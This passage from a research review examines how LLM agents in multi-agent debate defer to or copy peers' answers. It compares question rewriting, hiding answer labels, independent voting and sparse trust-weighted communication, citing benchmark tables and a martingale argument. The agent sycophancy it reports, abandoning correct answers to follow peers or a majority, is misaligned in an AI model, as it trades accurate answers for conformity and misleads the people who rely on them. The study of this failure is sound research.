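The system beat ordinary debate on five benchmarks and lost on TriviaQA when both used the same three GPT agents. On HotpotQA, a single GPT-4o agent did better than any group Pitre and colleagues tested, although they say the system outperformed every alternative.

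The comparison within the mixed group shows that rewriting produced much of the gain. This is weak evidence that copying had caused the errors, because some rewritten questions contain part of the solution. The new version of a problem about cinema tickets listed the calculations in order, and the new version of a dilemma about giving a favoured debater friendly judges asked whether favouritism undermines the integrity of a debate. Such hints would also help an agent that had no peers to copy. Accuracy was 10 to 23 points lower when the researchers used a rewriter that had not been trained on right answers. Testing single agents on the rewritten questions would show how much of the improvement depends on debate.

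Training the system costs under $2 per benchmark. Pitre and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, the debate costs about 1.9 cents per question and the stage after rewriting costs about 1.3 cents. Agents usually agreed within one or two rounds of the rewrite. But on five of the six benchmarks, a mixed group needed more rounds in total, including those before the rewrite, than in an ordinary debate (2.96 against 2.45 on TriviaQA, for example).

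Quick agreement is a doubtful goal, because the later *Diagnostic Study* by Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues found that consensus is a poor guide to right answers. CONSENSAGENT treats a stalled disagreement as a fault, though it may mean that one agent is holding on to the right answer. The system can also reopen a debate that reached agreement through copying. It addresses deference, but it would miss a dominant agent whose followers put its answer in their own words.

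*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang) tested instructions meant to make agents engage with one another's reasons. Agents had to name the medical facts behind their answers and take a position on each other's claims. Their reasoning then matched more closely, by 1.4 to 2.0 standard deviations. The instructions could make agreement less superficial, but the reasoning of agents that copied each other would also match closely.

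### Hiding who said what

A debate prompt usually labels which answer is the agent's own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and shuffled the answers. They tested this on five models and four benchmarks, using groups of five agents in which each agent read one peer's answer. The table shows some results for cases where the agent and its peer disagreed. The remaining agents gave some other answer.

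| Model and questions | Took peer's answer: labels → no labels | Kept own answer: labels → no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80.0% → 51.2% | 19.2% → 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 61.8% → 50.9% | 38.2% → 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3% → 39.2% | 39.2% → 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 23.3% → 30.2% | 53.5% → 45.9% |

Labels favoured the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the agent's own in the other two.

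The move towards an even split follows from the design. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so an agent without labels could not tell which answer was its own. It would choose each about equally often whether it judged them carefully or guessed. How often agents switched between right and wrong answers is better evidence. Without labels, Qwen2.5-32B gave up a right answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often on the medical questions, and corrected a mistake only 14.9% less often. These are relative falls, so they cannot be compared directly with the percentage points in Hussain and Nielbo's table, but the trade-off looks much more favourable.

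*Who Convinced Whom?* casts doubt on the explanation. The study swapped the labels on an agent's own answer and a peer's without changing the text of either. Labelling an answer as the agent's own multiplied its odds relative to the other answer by about 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. The order of the messages had little effect. The agents therefore favoured answers labelled as their own, whereas Choi and colleagues found the opposite bias, even in the same Llama model.

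The methods differ in two ways that might account for this. The agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* had to answer immediately, while those in the other study could reason first. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels, they also reworded the instruction to respond "based on the following other agents' opinions". The new wording covers all the listed answers, including the agent's own. Anonymity may therefore work partly because the prompt no longer singles out the peers' answers as the ones to build on. Changing the wording but keeping the labels would test this.

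Hiding names should also weaken dominance that rests on a title or reputation, but not the influence of an agent that never changes its position. It does not stop agents from converging, since Shu's agents became almost unanimous without seeing names. Anonymity can also hide useful information, such as the name of the expert that helped Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams.

### Voting without discussion

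Agents that answer separately and then vote cannot defer to or dominate one another, because none of them reads another's answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this method with two rounds of debate among five agents. The debates included a sparse version, in which each agent read only some of the others' answers, and a centralised version, in which a single agent combined everyone's answers in each round.

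| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on separate answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average score with both models and used less computation. For Qwen, its whole lead came from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, on which voting scored 99% and full debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic benchmark. Longer debates did worse, with full debate falling to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds.

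Discussion adds little to a vote if it mostly confirms the initial majority. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, groups of three agents that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a count for each answer and adds 1 for every peer that gives it. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5. It then reads one peer with the same counts. The peer is right with probability 3/5, which raises the agent's own probability to 4/6, and wrong with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. On average, the agent ends up with a probability of

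(3/5)(4/6) + (2/5)(3/6) = 3/5.

One agent may move a long way in either direction, but the average stays the same. A process with this property is called a martingale.

The result assumes that right and wrong answers have equal weight. If right answers come with better reasons and agents recognise those reasons as better, the average should rise. The proof therefore shows only that discussion adds nothing when agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory in which debate can beat a vote if at least one response already points strongly to the right answer.

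Choi and colleagues also tried making agents more conformist. One rule made an agent keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and another made it adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds of full debate, these rules raised Qwen's average accuracy from 71% to 75% and 76%, almost as high as the simple vote's. Too much deference to the majority can't have been the main problem in these debates, since more of it helped. The agents probably abandoned right answers for other reasons, as Ministral's agents seem to have done in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

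Voting fails when the majority is wrong and one member knows better. In a hidden profile, the facts that all members share suggest the wrong answer, and a vote confirms it. The mixed teams in Pappu and colleagues' study also did better with discussion than with a vote.

### Fewer connections

Limiting whose messages each agent reads could reduce both sycophancy and dominance, because each agent would face a smaller majority and no single agent could reach everyone directly. This limit changed the average by less than a point in the debates that Choi and colleagues compared with voting.

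*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) tested several versions with six agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agents answered 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, with up to three rounds of discussion.

| Who reads whom | GSM8K (mathematics) | LogiQA (logic) | StrategyQA (common sense) | Tokens per GSM8K question |
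|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with a vote on six answers | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Fixed ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| Two peers chosen by trust score | 81.8% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 4,200 |
| Full system | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

Connecting the agents in a ring or at random used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points, so having fewer peers did not by itself protect the agents from mistakes. Full debate beat a vote on all three benchmarks, unlike in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. The studies used different models and prompts, and neither study explains the difference in results.

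The full system did best. It chooses two peers for each agent based on their trust scores, confidence, how relevant their role is and whether they disagree with the agent. An agent's trust score rises when a checker rates its reasoning highly and when the agent agrees with the current majority. The checker may account for much of the gain, since ordinary debate has no checker. Without the trust scores, the system's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 81.5%, slightly below that of full debate.

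Trust scores could also make both failures worse. A lone agent with the right answer loses trust for disagreeing with the majority, and Gou and Liu warn that early success can give an agent lasting influence over the rest. They suggest adding some random connections to prevent this. The centralised debates in *Debate or Vote* are an extreme case of concentrated influence, and with both models they were less accurate than a single agent.
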